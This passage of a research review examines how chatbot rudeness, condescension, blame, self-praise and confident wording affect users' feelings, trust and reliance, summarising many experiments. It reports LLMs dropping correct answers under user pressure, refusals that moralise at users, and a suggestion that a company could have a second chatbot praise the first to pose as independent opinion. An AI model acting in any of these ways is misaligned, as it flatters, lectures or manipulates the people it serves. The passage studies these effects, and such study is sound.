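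Thuillard and colleagues ran two experiments with a wide range of tasks. In the first, 60 students took what they believed was a new intelligence test. The experimenter then told some that their score was among the lowest of all the students tested and that they had been extremely slow, told others that they were among the best and very fast, and gave the rest no feedback. All the students then counted backward from 1022 in steps of 13, scanned rows of characters, matched symbols to digits and put pictures in order. The criticized students did no worse on any of these tasks than the students who got no feedback. On the picture task, they were less accurate than the praised students, but neither group differed significantly from the students who got no feedback.

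In this experiment, the criticized students found their feedback more stressful than the praised students did, but they were no more anxious than students who received no feedback. Many of the criticized students offered the experimenter excuses, such as having slept badly, and this chance to explain themselves may have helped keep their anxiety down.

In the second, harsher experiment, 89 students worked on word puzzles, most of which the researchers had chosen because hardly anyone could solve them. Two groups then received written feedback that blamed their results on their own ability and used phrases such as "Extremely low score." One group's feedback was handwritten and supposedly came from the experimenter's supervisor. The other group's was a printout that supposedly came from new deep-learning software. The experimenter delivered both kinds of feedback in a closed folder and claimed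 not to know what it said, so nobody could make excuses. A third group had a five-minute break instead of feedback.

Both criticized groups were angrier and in a worse mood than the group without feedback. They also reported more stress, although the increase in the computer group just missed statistical significance. But their attention scores were almost the same as everyone else's, and they showed no loss of creativity. On a second set of word puzzles, students solved an average of 9.1 out of 15 after criticism from a human, 8.5 after criticism from a computer and 7.8 after no feedback. When asked to think of uses for a brick, students criticized by a computer scored 6.0 points for the number of ideas, compared with 4.2 for those who got no feedback. These results suggest that criticism doesn't generally hurt imaginative work.

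In the paper's framework, people can block criticism out, dwell on it and lose concentration, or try harder to prove it wrong. The paper concludes that the students mostly blocked it out and felt somewhat worse for it. The higher score on the brick task may reflect extra effort, but it was the only sign of it, and one isolated result is weak evidence in experiments with so many measures. With about 30 people per group, the second experiment could also have missed a moderate drop in performance.

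The students in these experiments received harsh criticism only once, before the tasks, so the results don't show that people can ignore it indefinitely. Thuillard and colleagues point out that repeated criticism, or criticism during the work, could be harder to block out, and this is closer to what a persistently rude chatbot would do. Other research has often found worse performance. A large 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi, which Thuillard and colleagues cite, found that feedback made performance worse in about a third of cases, particularly when it threatened people's self-esteem. A user who gets one insulting reply while writing a report will probably be annoyed but finish the report about as well as they would have otherwise. There is much less evidence on the effect of getting an insult every few minutes.

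### Shame and confidence

People seem to feel less ashamed when they know their critic is a machine than when it is a person, but they can lose more confidence. This evidence comes from workplace research, where the criticism is harsh but not insulting. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* reports three experiments with 772 full-time employees in total. In the first two, participants imagined getting a monthly review that called their work late and full of errors and ranked them in the bottom 30% of their department. In the third, they suggested ideas for an office coffee area and were then falsely told that their ideas ranked in the bottom 30%. The criticism came from either a manager or an AI system, in the same or nearly the same words. The table shows average ratings out of 5, where confidence means people's belief in their ability to do the work.

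| Participants | Shame: manager | Shame: AI | Confidence: manager | Confidence: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 in China, imagined review | 3.59 | 3.34 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| 207 in the US, imagined review | 3.47 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 2.63 |
| 272 in China, after a creative task | 3.04 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.46 |

The pattern is the same in all three experiments, though most of the differences are small. None had a group without criticism, so they show which critic did more damage but not how much either did. Two experiments also asked whether people would withdraw from work, for example by thinking about staying away. People who felt more ashamed or less confident had a stronger intention to withdraw, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone withdrew.

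One proposed explanation for the loss of confidence is that an AI system seems objective, which makes its criticism harder to dismiss. To test this, the researchers gave participants in the third experiment a quiz about AI. They told a random half that they had done better than 90% of people, and the other half that they had done better than only 10%. Among those who thought they knew a lot about AI, confidence was 2.40 after criticism from the AI and 3.07 after criticism from a manager. Among the others, the two scores were close (2.52 after criticism from the AI and 2.61 after criticism from a manager).

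This fits the explanation, but most of the change was in the manager's group. Success on the quiz was associated with higher confidence among people the manager criticized, but not among those the AI criticized. Perhaps good news about their knowledge of AI helps people withstand a manager's criticism but not an AI's.

### Anger, fairness and intent

*Shame or Anger?* (2026), published in Behavioral Sciences, also found more shame after criticism from a manager and more anger after criticism from an AI system. In its first study, 265 employees in China read about criticism of a fictional colleague, Chen Yu, and rated how Chen Yu would feel. Shame averaged 3.57 out of 5 when the critic was a manager and 2.88 when the critic was an AI evaluation system called AX-300. Anger averaged 2.05 with the manager and 2.25 with the AI.

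The effect sizes are about 0.89 for shame and 0.27 for anger, calculated by dividing each difference by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how much people's answers varied. The paper gives effect sizes of 0.78 for shame and 0.76 for anger, but those numbers are the pooled standard deviations themselves. The effect on anger is therefore small, and it concerns what people expect someone else to feel.

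The second study surveyed 659 employees at nine companies. Those who reported more negative feedback from AI also reported more anger, with a correlation of 0.33. The link was stronger among people who disliked algorithmic decisions. But the survey can't show whether the feedback or the anger came first, and angry employees may remember more criticism. The questions also covered mild events, such as an automatic reminder about a late task.

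In Ludlage's experiment, by contrast, people were angrier when they thought the rude partner was human. The results may differ because people were angry about different things. A rude remark in conversation is more offensive if someone means it, and people may more easily excuse a chatbot that can't mean anything. One of Pepper's opponents disliked its comments but said, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it." An employee who gets a bad rating from an AI system may instead be angry about the procedure, because the system can't take circumstances into account and nobody can argue with it. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment has compared insults and ratings from the same sources.

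Qin, Zhou and Zhong (2025) found a similar leniency toward machines in *Why human mistakes hurt more?*. In their experiment with 250 people, human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the errors were minor or serious. This makes it less likely that people generally react more angrily to machines, although the experiment tested mistakes rather than insults.

People seem to find harsh words less fair from a machine than from a person. In Thuillard and colleagues' second experiment, students rated the computer's feedback as less fair than the supervisor's, even though the text was the same. They also said the computer's feedback distracted them less. The fairness ratings measured whether students felt treated politely and with dignity and respect, not whether they thought the verdict was accurate. A person can find a machine's criticism disrespectful and still believe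 it, which helps reconcile this result with the loss of confidence seen in the experiments on managers and AI. For example, a user whose chatbot says that "only an idiot" would leave out the last row of a spreadsheet may resent the remark and still conclude that they are bad at spreadsheets.

Thuillard and colleagues suggest that the students may have protected their self-esteem by calling the feedback unfair. Self-esteem did not fall significantly in either group. Another possibility is that the computer violated the students' expectations. People may accept a bad score from a program but not a remark about how they struggled with a simple task, which sounds like something a person would say.

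People may also direct their anger or disappointment at whoever chose to use the machine. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, gave 192 Hungarian employees the same imaginary performance review, which praised them for meeting deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to communication. Those told that their supervisor had sent unedited AI-generated text felt worse, were less motivated and expected a worse relationship with the supervisor than those told that the supervisor had written it. When the supervisor had written the review and used AI only to polish it, employees responded about as favorably as they did to a fully human review. Their general anxiety about AI explained little of the difference in responses. They may have minded that their boss hadn't made an effort, which has little to do with how they would react to criticism from a chatbot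 they had chosen to consult.

Intent seems to matter less for more basic feelings of rejection. In *How low can you go?* (2004), Zadro, Williams and Richardson had people play Cyberball, an online ball-throwing game. After a while, the other players stopped throwing the ball to some participants. These participants reported a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaning, and lower self-esteem, than those who kept getting the ball, even when they thought the other players were computer-controlled. In a second experiment, this also happened when participants knew the other players were following a script and had no choice.

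People can feel hurt by Cyberball without believing that anyone meant to hurt them, even though the program only ignores them and never insults them. A chatbot that refuses to continue a conversation might have a similar effect, but Cyberball excludes the player from a group, and a conversation with a chatbot usually has no group. Thuillard and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Sauer and others in which people who were given negative feedback and socially excluded still performed their tasks as well as before.

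### Insults that people ask for

Some people enjoy a rude chatbot. In Ludlage's experiment, several participants who knew they were talking to a chatbot described its rudeness as funny, sassy or entertaining. Reactions to the rude "human" included surprise and mild curiosity, but hardly any amusement. These descriptions come from an LLM's summaries of participants' written answers, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that people find it easier to treat rudeness as a joke when they know a machine produced it.

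None of these participants had asked for rudeness, whereas some users request a "roast," a series of comic insults. Suppose a man pastes his dating profile into a chatbot and asks it to be merciless, and it replies, "This reads like a form you filled in at the dentist." He probably laughs, because he chose the subject, expected exaggeration and can stop whenever he likes. If he had only asked for a spelling check, the same sentence would shock him more and would look like the chatbot's honest opinion of him.

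Agreeing to play a competitive game does not have the same effect. Pepper's opponents had agreed to play against a robot, and taunts are common in many games, but the discouraged players did not know that the robot would call them terrible players, and they ended up in a worse mood. Roth and colleagues suggest that game developers could use expressive opponents to make games more enjoyable. Their participants liked the game less when the opponent was discouraging, so a developer would do better to make such taunts optional. A player who switches them on may well enjoy them, and may enjoy winning even more afterwards.

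Even a requested insult can hurt. Insincere flattery improved people's mood in Fogg and Nass's experiment, so insults the user knows are exaggerated could worsen it, especially if they touch on something the user already worries about. Consent also has limits. The man with the dating profile asked for jokes about his writing, and he may not be amused by jokes about his weight or his divorce, or he might stop enjoying the jokes halfway through without saying so. A request for insults is a much weaker safeguard if it comes from a young child or someone who is suicidal.

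None of the experiments discussed here gave the same insults to people who had asked for them and people who hadn't. Comparing users who request roasts with users who don't would not show whether asking for insults changes their effect, because people who like being teased are probably more likely to ask. Researchers could instead recruit only people who are willing to be roasted and randomly assign them to receive insults either on request or unexpectedly during an ordinary task. Participants would have to know in advance that they might be insulted, which would make the unexpected insults less surprising.

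## How condescension and blame affect whether people accept advice

A condescending reply can contain good advice and no rude words. If the tone leads people to ignore the advice, they miss any benefit from it, and that loss can matter far more than a few minutes of irritation.

Explanations of how condescension and blame could affect whether people accept advice usually start with politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in 1987. In this theory, people have a "positive face," the wish for respect, and a "negative face," the wish for freedom to choose. Speech that damages either one is a "face threat." Interruptions threaten both, according to Wilkie, Jack and Littlewood (2005), who studied automated telephone services that interrupt calls with unrelated proposals. Advice also threatens negative face slightly because it tells people what to do, so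 speakers usually soften it.

The table shows one piece of advice in three forms. The invented user keeps all the family photos on a single laptop.

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Copying the photos to a second drive would protect them if the laptop fails." |
| Blunt | "Copy the photos to a second drive. If the laptop fails, you lose them all." |
| Condescending | "I'll keep this simple for you. Laptops can fail, so just copy the photos to a second drive and don't worry about the details." |

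All three replies recommend the same action for the same reason. The blunt one is an order, which puts more pressure on negative face, but it doesn't comment on the user. The condescending one expresses a low opinion of the user's intelligence, which is irrelevant to the photos, and discourages questions.

A user who notices the slight may feel reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. She might leave the photos where they are just to show that a program doesn't decide for her. She may also trust the chatbot's argument less, reasoning that if it misjudged her, it may have misjudged the risk to her photos. But she may still copy the photos, just as the annoyed taxpayer still used the chatbot's figure, or she may lose confidence and do whatever the chatbot recommends from then on.

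Research by Motley, cited in *ELEPHANT* (2025), found that people are more likely to take polite advice than harsh or imperative advice. *ELEPHANT*, a test of how far LLMs flatter and accommodate their users, still counts hedging as a possible fault, since some users need firm guidance. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) directly measured reactance, the urge to resist perceived pressure, which averaged 2.75 when an LLM held to its own position and 2.09 when it adapted its position to the user's. Whether the LLM paid compliments or stayed neutral made no significant difference. Disagreement seems to have provoked more resistance than a lack of warmth did, but the study didn't test a condescending manner.

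Presuming too much about users may also make them less likely to take advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people asked an LLM about their personal relationships on five consecutive days. After the first session, those with a personalized LLM reported taking less of its advice than those with an ordinary one. *Tailored to you* suggests this was reactance, because a system that seems to know someone before building any rapport can feel presumptuous. By the last session, the gap had narrowed considerably.

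Face threats also occur in routine output, such as refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that LLMs refusing requests often judged the request unacceptable and told the user how to behave, but rarely apologized or showed empathy. They offered an alternative or changed the topic in 55% of refusals. The paper analyzed the wording of refusals, so it doesn't establish how users felt about them.

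### Rude but reliable machines

Long before LLMs, researchers studied automation etiquette, the conventions people expect a machine to follow when it communicates. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) studied "largely unpersonified machines," which are not designed to seem like people. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a flight simulator in which an automated adviser helped them diagnose engine faults. The adviser was right 60% or 80% of the time, and it either followed good etiquette or violated it.

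People diagnosed faults less efficiently with the more reliable adviser when it was rude than when it was polite. They did nearly as well with a polite adviser that was right 60% of the time as with a rude one that was right 80% of the time.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a user follows advice in a share *f* of cases, regardless of its quality, and otherwise uses their own judgment. If the advice is right with probability *r* and the user alone is right with probability *q*, then:

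accuracy = f × r + (1 − f) × q

If a user would be right 40% of the time alone, following an 80% reliable adviser in half of all cases would make them right 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6), the same as always following a 60% reliable adviser. In this invented example, rudeness that halved reliance would cancel out 20 percentage points of reliability. Rudeness may have worked differently in the simulator. Good etiquette there included not placing heavy demands on the operator's attention, so the rude adviser may simply have been distracting. Sixteen people are also too few for a precise estimate.

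In a Clemson University master's thesis, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) repeated the comparison with 204 students and got nearly the opposite result. Some students played a taxi dispatcher who had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map. Others did the same task as a battlefield commander matching military units. An on-screen aid listed possible pairs, either in random order or ranked from best to worst. The aid was again right 60% or 80% of the time.

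After each choice, the students received a message. The polite messages praised success ("great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up") and apologized for bad news. The rude ones acknowledged success curtly and blamed the student for failure ("you are wrong, you cost the company the fare").

In the taxi task, students who got the rude messages chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the polite group. In the battlefield task, the two groups did about equally well. When the aid ranked the pairs, the rude group reported relying on it more (59.8 compared with 53.0 on a scale from 10 to 100). Overall trust did not differ, but students in the rude group found the work more demanding and were less confident that they could manage without the aid.

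The published version of the study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, concludes that bad etiquette can increase reliance. Greater reliance improved performance with the most capable aid, the ranked list that was right 80% of the time. Blame seems to have raised *f* in the formula, and accuracy rose because the aid was better than the students. The same increase in *f* would have lowered accuracy if the aid had been worse than its users.

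In both experiments, even a plain machine's manners affected how well people worked with it, regardless of its accuracy, but the effects went in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the simulator's adviser was rude while people were working, whereas the Clemson messages came after each choice and may have made students doubt themselves.

The Clemson result is also uncertain. The rude messages about mistakes were red and had exclamation marks, so color may have caught the students' attention as much as tone did. The thesis treats each student's four blocks of trials as if they came from different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

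If people rely more on less polite machines, they should also accept more false answers from them. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin tested this in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. They gave 120 students a difficult 30-question quiz and help from a simulated chatbot, which answered nine of the questions falsely. For example, it said Hearst Castle in California was designed by Giancarlo Fabbroni, an invented immigrant, rather than by Julia Morgan. Some students saw neutral replies, and others saw the same replies with politeness markers such as "with respect."

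Students chose the neutral chatbot's false answer on 25% of questions and the polite chatbot's on 20%. These percentages must be shares of all 30 questions to fit the quiz scores, so students accepted about seven and a half of the nine false answers from the neutral chatbot and six from the polite one. Both groups accepted about 19 of the 21 correct answers. The trust students reported did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the effect.

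This fits the Clemson finding, although a neutral reply is not a rude one. An LLM wrote the polite phrases, however, and some were odd. The polite version of the Fabbroni answer ended by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry," which makes the claim sound doubtful. Students also reported more mental effort with the polite chatbot, perhaps because of such awkward wording. A fairer test would use polite phrases that sound natural and express no doubt.

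Tutoring is different because a tutor is supposed to make students less dependent on help. Guyton cites a 2018 study by Yang and Dorneich in which good etiquette in an automated tutor improved motivation, confidence, satisfaction and performance. A tutor that makes students doubt themselves might get them to copy more of its answers, but that would be weak evidence that they are learning.

### A telephone system that blamed its callers

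The Clemson students had made the mistakes that the messages blamed them for, but Clifford Nass, the Stanford researcher behind CASA, studied what happens when a machine blames people for its own errors. In *The Social Psychology of Handheld Devices* (Nass, 2009), people shopped on Amazon through a telephone system that repeatedly failed to recognize what they said. Its responses blamed the system, the caller or nobody. *Wired for Speech* (Sproat, 2006), a review of a book by Nass and Scott Brave, gives examples of blaming the system ("I'm sorry, I did not understand you") and blaming the caller ("You are speaking too quickly, please slow down").

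Nass concluded that designers should make a system modest or neutral if they want people to like it, and arrogant if they want it to seem intelligent. Similarly, people find a harsh film critic unpleasant but clever. But seeming clever did not make the arrogant system more useful. Nass also reported that a telephone system that blamed the caller was less effective than one that blamed outside circumstances, such as noise on the line.

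This seems to conflict with the Clemson result, where blame was associated with better performance. The accuracy of the blame may explain the difference. A student who has picked the wrong taxi can accept the criticism and check the list more carefully next time, but a caller who has spoken clearly knows the mistake wasn't theirs and has good reason to think less of the system. This is only a guess, because no experiment has compared true and false blame on the same task. A blaming message can also be helpful, as "please slow down" is when the caller really is speaking too fast.

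Blaming someone else can even make a system popular. Nass describes a test with the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office. When users said its answer had not helped, the paperclip said it was angry and suggested telling Microsoft "how bad their help system is." Users came to love the paperclip, although its help had not improved, and were furious at Microsoft.

### Cold replies and condescending replies

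Current LLMs rarely blame users for mistakes, and developers worry more about the opposite problem, sycophancy. Making a chatbot less agreeable is one remedy, but users may then find it disrespectful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement and change its position only if the user gave a good reason. Two other versions were sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no instructions about its manner.

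In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of the four chatbot versions. They rated the objective version lower than the baseline on trust (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41). They also rated it the least respectful of the four, at 3.66 against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

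The objective version was much harder to talk out of a correct answer. Naveed and Fain tested this separately with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on general-knowledge questions without any pressure, so the objective version did better because it gave in less often, not because it knew more.

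The gap between accuracy and approval is therefore real, but it does not mean that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants were discussing matters of opinion and never saw the accuracy results.

Their behavior also changed less than their ratings. People changed their opinion rating in 36.1% of discussions with the objective version and 37.7% with the baseline. The objective version did seem to lower people's confidence, which fell in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6%, although the overall test across the four versions was not quite significant. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails after getting feedback from one of the versions. Those with the objective version added an average of about 15 words, compared with about 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but the final emails were no better or worse.

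These ratings don't show how people react to condescension, because the objective version was instructed to remain respectful and helpful. It was probably colder than the others, in that it offered less validation, but condescension implies a low opinion of the user's ability and can sound very warm. "I disagree, because the trials of a four-day week were too short" is cold without being belittling, while "How lovely that you're taking an interest in economics!" is friendly and belittling. Instructing a chatbot to be warmer would not necessarily remove condescension and might increase it.

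Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed both how often the LLM agreed and how it spoke, so they cannot tell which change people disliked.

### Tone and evidence in persuasion

Separating the effect of tone from that of agreement requires replies that reach the same verdict in different words. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Every reply in the experiment said the poster was in the wrong. LLMs then rewrote the replies to be more receptive by acknowledging the poster's view, hedging and stressing points of agreement, while keeping the verdict.

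The 200 participants rated rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. For replies originally written by an LLM, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because these were already much more receptive than the human ones. Participants also thought the posters would be more likely to listen to the rewritten replies. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favor the rewrite, the average was 1.00 for human replies and 0.24 for LLM replies.

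The preference was at least as strong among participants who agreed that the poster had behaved badly, so sympathy for the poster does not explain it. This is good evidence that people dislike a dismissive tone even when they accept the verdict, but weaker evidence that tone changes behavior, because the participants were predicting how somebody else would react.

Changing an LLM's tone can also change its judgment. Isley and colleagues tested whether LLMs judged people more kindly when the person involved told the story than when a neutral narrator did. A score of 0.5 means the narrator made no difference, and higher scores mean the LLM favored the user. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When it instead wrote its answer first and then reworded it, the score was 0.48. Developers who want to remove condescension would do better to settle the content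 before adjusting the tone.

For false beliefs, the content seems to matter most. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory, rated their confidence in it, discussed it with an LLM and rated their confidence again. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

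Two of these changes should have provoked reactance. Some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and others that they would debate it. The conversations still reduced belief about as much as before. The effect weakened substantially only when the LLM was told to persuade without facts or arguments. Costello and colleagues chose groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

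These results count against the idea that any threat to people's freedom makes them resist persuasion. They provide less evidence about condescension, because the debate group got a different description of the conversation, not a ruder LLM. A person may enjoy an open debate and still stop listening to an opponent who treats them as a fool. Testing this would require giving believers the same evidence in either a respectful or a condescending tone, then measuring their beliefs again.

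How much people like a machine doesn't reliably predict whether they follow its advice. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which the researcher Scott-Sharoni found that the more humanlike people rated an AI agent, the less likely they were to change their answers to match its answers. In another experiment, on moral decisions such as what to do after a restaurant undercharges you, participants liked a humanlike voice agent better but listened more to a robotic one. Scott-Sharoni thinks this is because people see machines as more objective than humans. If so, a friendlier tone might make a chatbot more pleasant but less influential, and people might follow a stiff chatbot's advice more than they should.

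### Chatbots that confront people on purpose

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) suggest in *Antagonistic AI* that chatbots have become too agreeable, and that deliberately disagreeable, confrontational or rude systems could make users question their assumptions or build resilience. One idea from their design workshop is a "Coming Out Assistant" that plays a homophobic person. Someone preparing for a painful conversation with a relative could rehearse it with this assistant, but not with a chatbot that was always kind.

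Cai and colleagues set three conditions for using hostile chatbots responsibly. Users have to consent after a thorough briefing and be able to stop easily at any moment. Designers have to consider the context, including the user's psychological state, because the same words can affect people very differently. They also have to make sure users understand what the hostility is for, which may cushion its effect.

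These conditions are sensible but hard to meet. As with requested roasts, users may become uncomfortable without saying so, and a chatbot usually cannot detect this. A briefing can describe the kind of remark to expect, but not how it will feel. Someone who has started to believe the abuse may also not press the stop button.

Advice also probably doesn't need hostility to be challenging. Costello and colleagues' LLM changed strongly held beliefs with evidence, and the rewritten Reddit replies told people they were in the wrong without belittling them. In the Clemson study, rudeness made students less confident and more reliant on the machine. If that result holds up, being rude to people to make them think for themselves could even have the opposite effect.

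Hostility is easier to justify when users want practice than when they want advice. In a rehearsal, a character speaks the homophobic lines and the user practices answering them. If the chatbot then drops the role to comment on how the user did, a blunt but respectful assessment would serve the user better than contempt. The proposals come from a workshop and a review of earlier research, so experiments still need to test whether such rehearsals help in the real conversation.

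## How self-praise and certainty affect trust and reliance

Users who believe a chatbot's self-praise may accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. Nass thought that arrogance makes a system seem intelligent, and his group tested the effects of self-praise in the early 1990s.

In a 22-person experiment in *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, Steuer and Tauber, 1994), people whose computer praised itself rated it as more helpful than did people whose computer criticized itself. In another experiment, with 44 participants, people believed praise of a computer more when it came from a different computer, and that praise seemed friendlier. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), a short paper from the same line of research, adds that criticizing another computer seemed less friendly than self-criticism. These results are all ratings, so they don't show whether anyone relied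 more on the computer.

The two results are compatible because the first experiment varied what the computer said about itself, while the second varied which computer gave the praise. Both results would hold, for example, if people rated a computer 5 out of 10 after it criticized itself, 6 after it praised itself and 7 after another computer praised it. People seem to give self-praise some weight, but less than praise from another source, much as an employer relies more on a reference than on an applicant's own account. The first experiment doesn't show whether self-praise raised the ratings or self-criticism lowered them, and 22 people are too few to estimate the size of either effect.

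The 1993 paper also found that people treated different voices as distinct agents. A company could exploit this by having a second chatbot praise the first one's answers. Users might mistake the praise for an independent opinion, although the same company, and possibly the same model, produced both the answers and the praise.

Among people, self-praise is a risky way to win trust. *Impression management attenuates the effect of ability on trust in economic exchange* (2022) found that self-promotion lowered trust overall. *When Boastful Word of Mouth Helps versus Hurts Social Perceptions and Persuasion* (Packard et al., 2016) found that people dislike boasting but that it can still make a recommendation more persuasive. The outcome depended on other cues about whether to trust the speaker, and boasting made listeners wary when those cues were poor. If the same holds for chatbots, a boast would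 work best on users who already trust the chatbot, and those users are also the least likely to check its answers.

### Dominant and submissive computers

A computer can express confidence without praising itself. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive. Each person then worked on a desert survival problem with one of two computers. The dominant computer made assertions, gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions, made suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second. Both gave the same basic information.

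On average, people rated the dominant and submissive computers as equally competent. But dominant and submissive people each preferred the computer that matched their own style. When the styles matched, people also rated the computer as more competent and friendlier, enjoyed the interaction more and were more satisfied with their own performance.

A confident manner therefore didn't impress everyone, and an average across all users would have hidden the disagreement. But each combination of user and computer type had only 12 people, and the dominant computer differed in several ways at once, so confidence may not have been the feature that mattered. The experiment also measured users' opinions, not whether they followed the computer's suggestions, so they could have enjoyed working with a computer similar to themselves and still ignored its advice.

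### An authoritative LLM

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested a similar contrast with an LLM in *The Bots of Persuasion*. They had 360 people each spend three minutes talking to one of eight versions of GPT-4o, all of which asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. The researchers instructed each version to be authoritative or submissive, optimistic or pessimistic, and rational or emotional. The authoritative versions were supposed to make statements, avoid questions and say "we" instead of "I," and the submissive ones to sound apologetic and hesitant.

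Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate and rated their trust in the chatbot. Authority had no significant effect on either. Pessimism lowered stated trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. Yet people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot tended to donate slightly more, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Across all versions, people who trusted the chatbot more also gave more, about €0.97 for each additional point of trust. A fundraiser who measured only trust would have avoided pessimism and might have raised less money as a result.

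The donation experiment doesn't rule out an effect of an authoritative manner, because many participants may not have noticed how authoritative the chatbot was. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether it was authoritative or submissive. When it was both submissive and optimistic, fewer than a quarter recognized it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. The authoritative versions also did not use significantly more words expressing certainty. Donations are also an imperfect measure of reliance. There is no correct amount to give, so the experiment can't show whether anyone trusted the chatbot too much.

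### Certainty and reliance

Studies of expressed certainty usually use questions that have correct answers. Kim and colleagues (2024) compared answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" with more confident ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) summarizes this experiment and several others as finding that conveying uncertainty can reduce reliance on LLMs. Later experiments have examined more closely which wordings people rely on and which errors they miss.

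Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions and only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's." Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Each person did this in English and one other language (French, German or Japanese), with 45 people for each pair of languages. When the wording was confident, people relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

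High reliance does no harm if the answers are right, so Rathi and colleagues multiplied it by how often strongly worded answers were wrong:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers people rely on × share of those answers that are wrong

GPT-4o was wrong in 11.3% of its strongly worded English answers. Multiplying that by the reliance rate of 0.663 gives a risk of about 7.5%. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 38% of such answers, so its risk was about 25%. Newer models will have different error rates, but the same calculation applies. It assumes that people would rely on the AI equally for the exam questions used to measure error rates and the geography questions used to measure reliance.

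GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, so hedging did less to protect them from overreliance. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people discount expressions of doubt in a language where they are common. Users of any language might likewise learn to ignore "perhaps" if a chatbot adds it to every answer.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is," even more than on emphatic ones. This may be because "I am 100% sure" makes people consider whether the speaker could be wrong. Most LLM errors are worded plainly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and only 2.1% used assertive language. Plain errors therefore probably mislead more people than emphatic ones, which are more memorable but much rarer.

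### Errors that confident wording hides

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied how closely people examine what an AI tells them. Each of 800 participants saw an image and a short text about a moral situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable and an explanation for that verdict. In many of the explanations, the researchers left out a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the wording from hedged ("might," "perhaps") to confident ("definitely," "without doubt"). Participants said whether the explanation contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

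| Wording | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Stated trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording led fewer people to report an error but had no significant effect on agreement or stated trust. The percentages reporting an error seem to include explanations without errors, because they are too low to be averages for the flawed ones alone. Some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which were also the errors people found hardest to notice.

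People missed more errors without becoming more trusting, possibly because the additional missed errors changed average trust very little. Among people who read a flawed explanation, average trust was 3.12 for those who missed the error and 1.99 for those who noticed it, a difference of 1.13 points. If confident wording caused ten more people in every hundred to miss an error, average trust would rise by only about 0.11 points (0.10 × 1.13). An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect that change, so a survey can show stable trust even when a tenth of users stop noticing mistakes.

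In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had 115 people judge 15 invented chatbot conversations about medical problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. Confident or tentative phrasing made little difference to trust, while inaccurate advice received trust ratings about two points lower on a seven-point scale. However, 36% of participants still thought the advice was accurate in the inaccurate conversation about a headache with visual disturbance.

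As in the donation experiment, the change in tone may have been too subtle, since participants generally thought the chatbots sounded confident regardless of phrasing. The 15 conversations also didn't combine every tone with every level of accuracy, so the study can't fully separate their effects. It measured stated trust and intentions, not whether people followed the advice.

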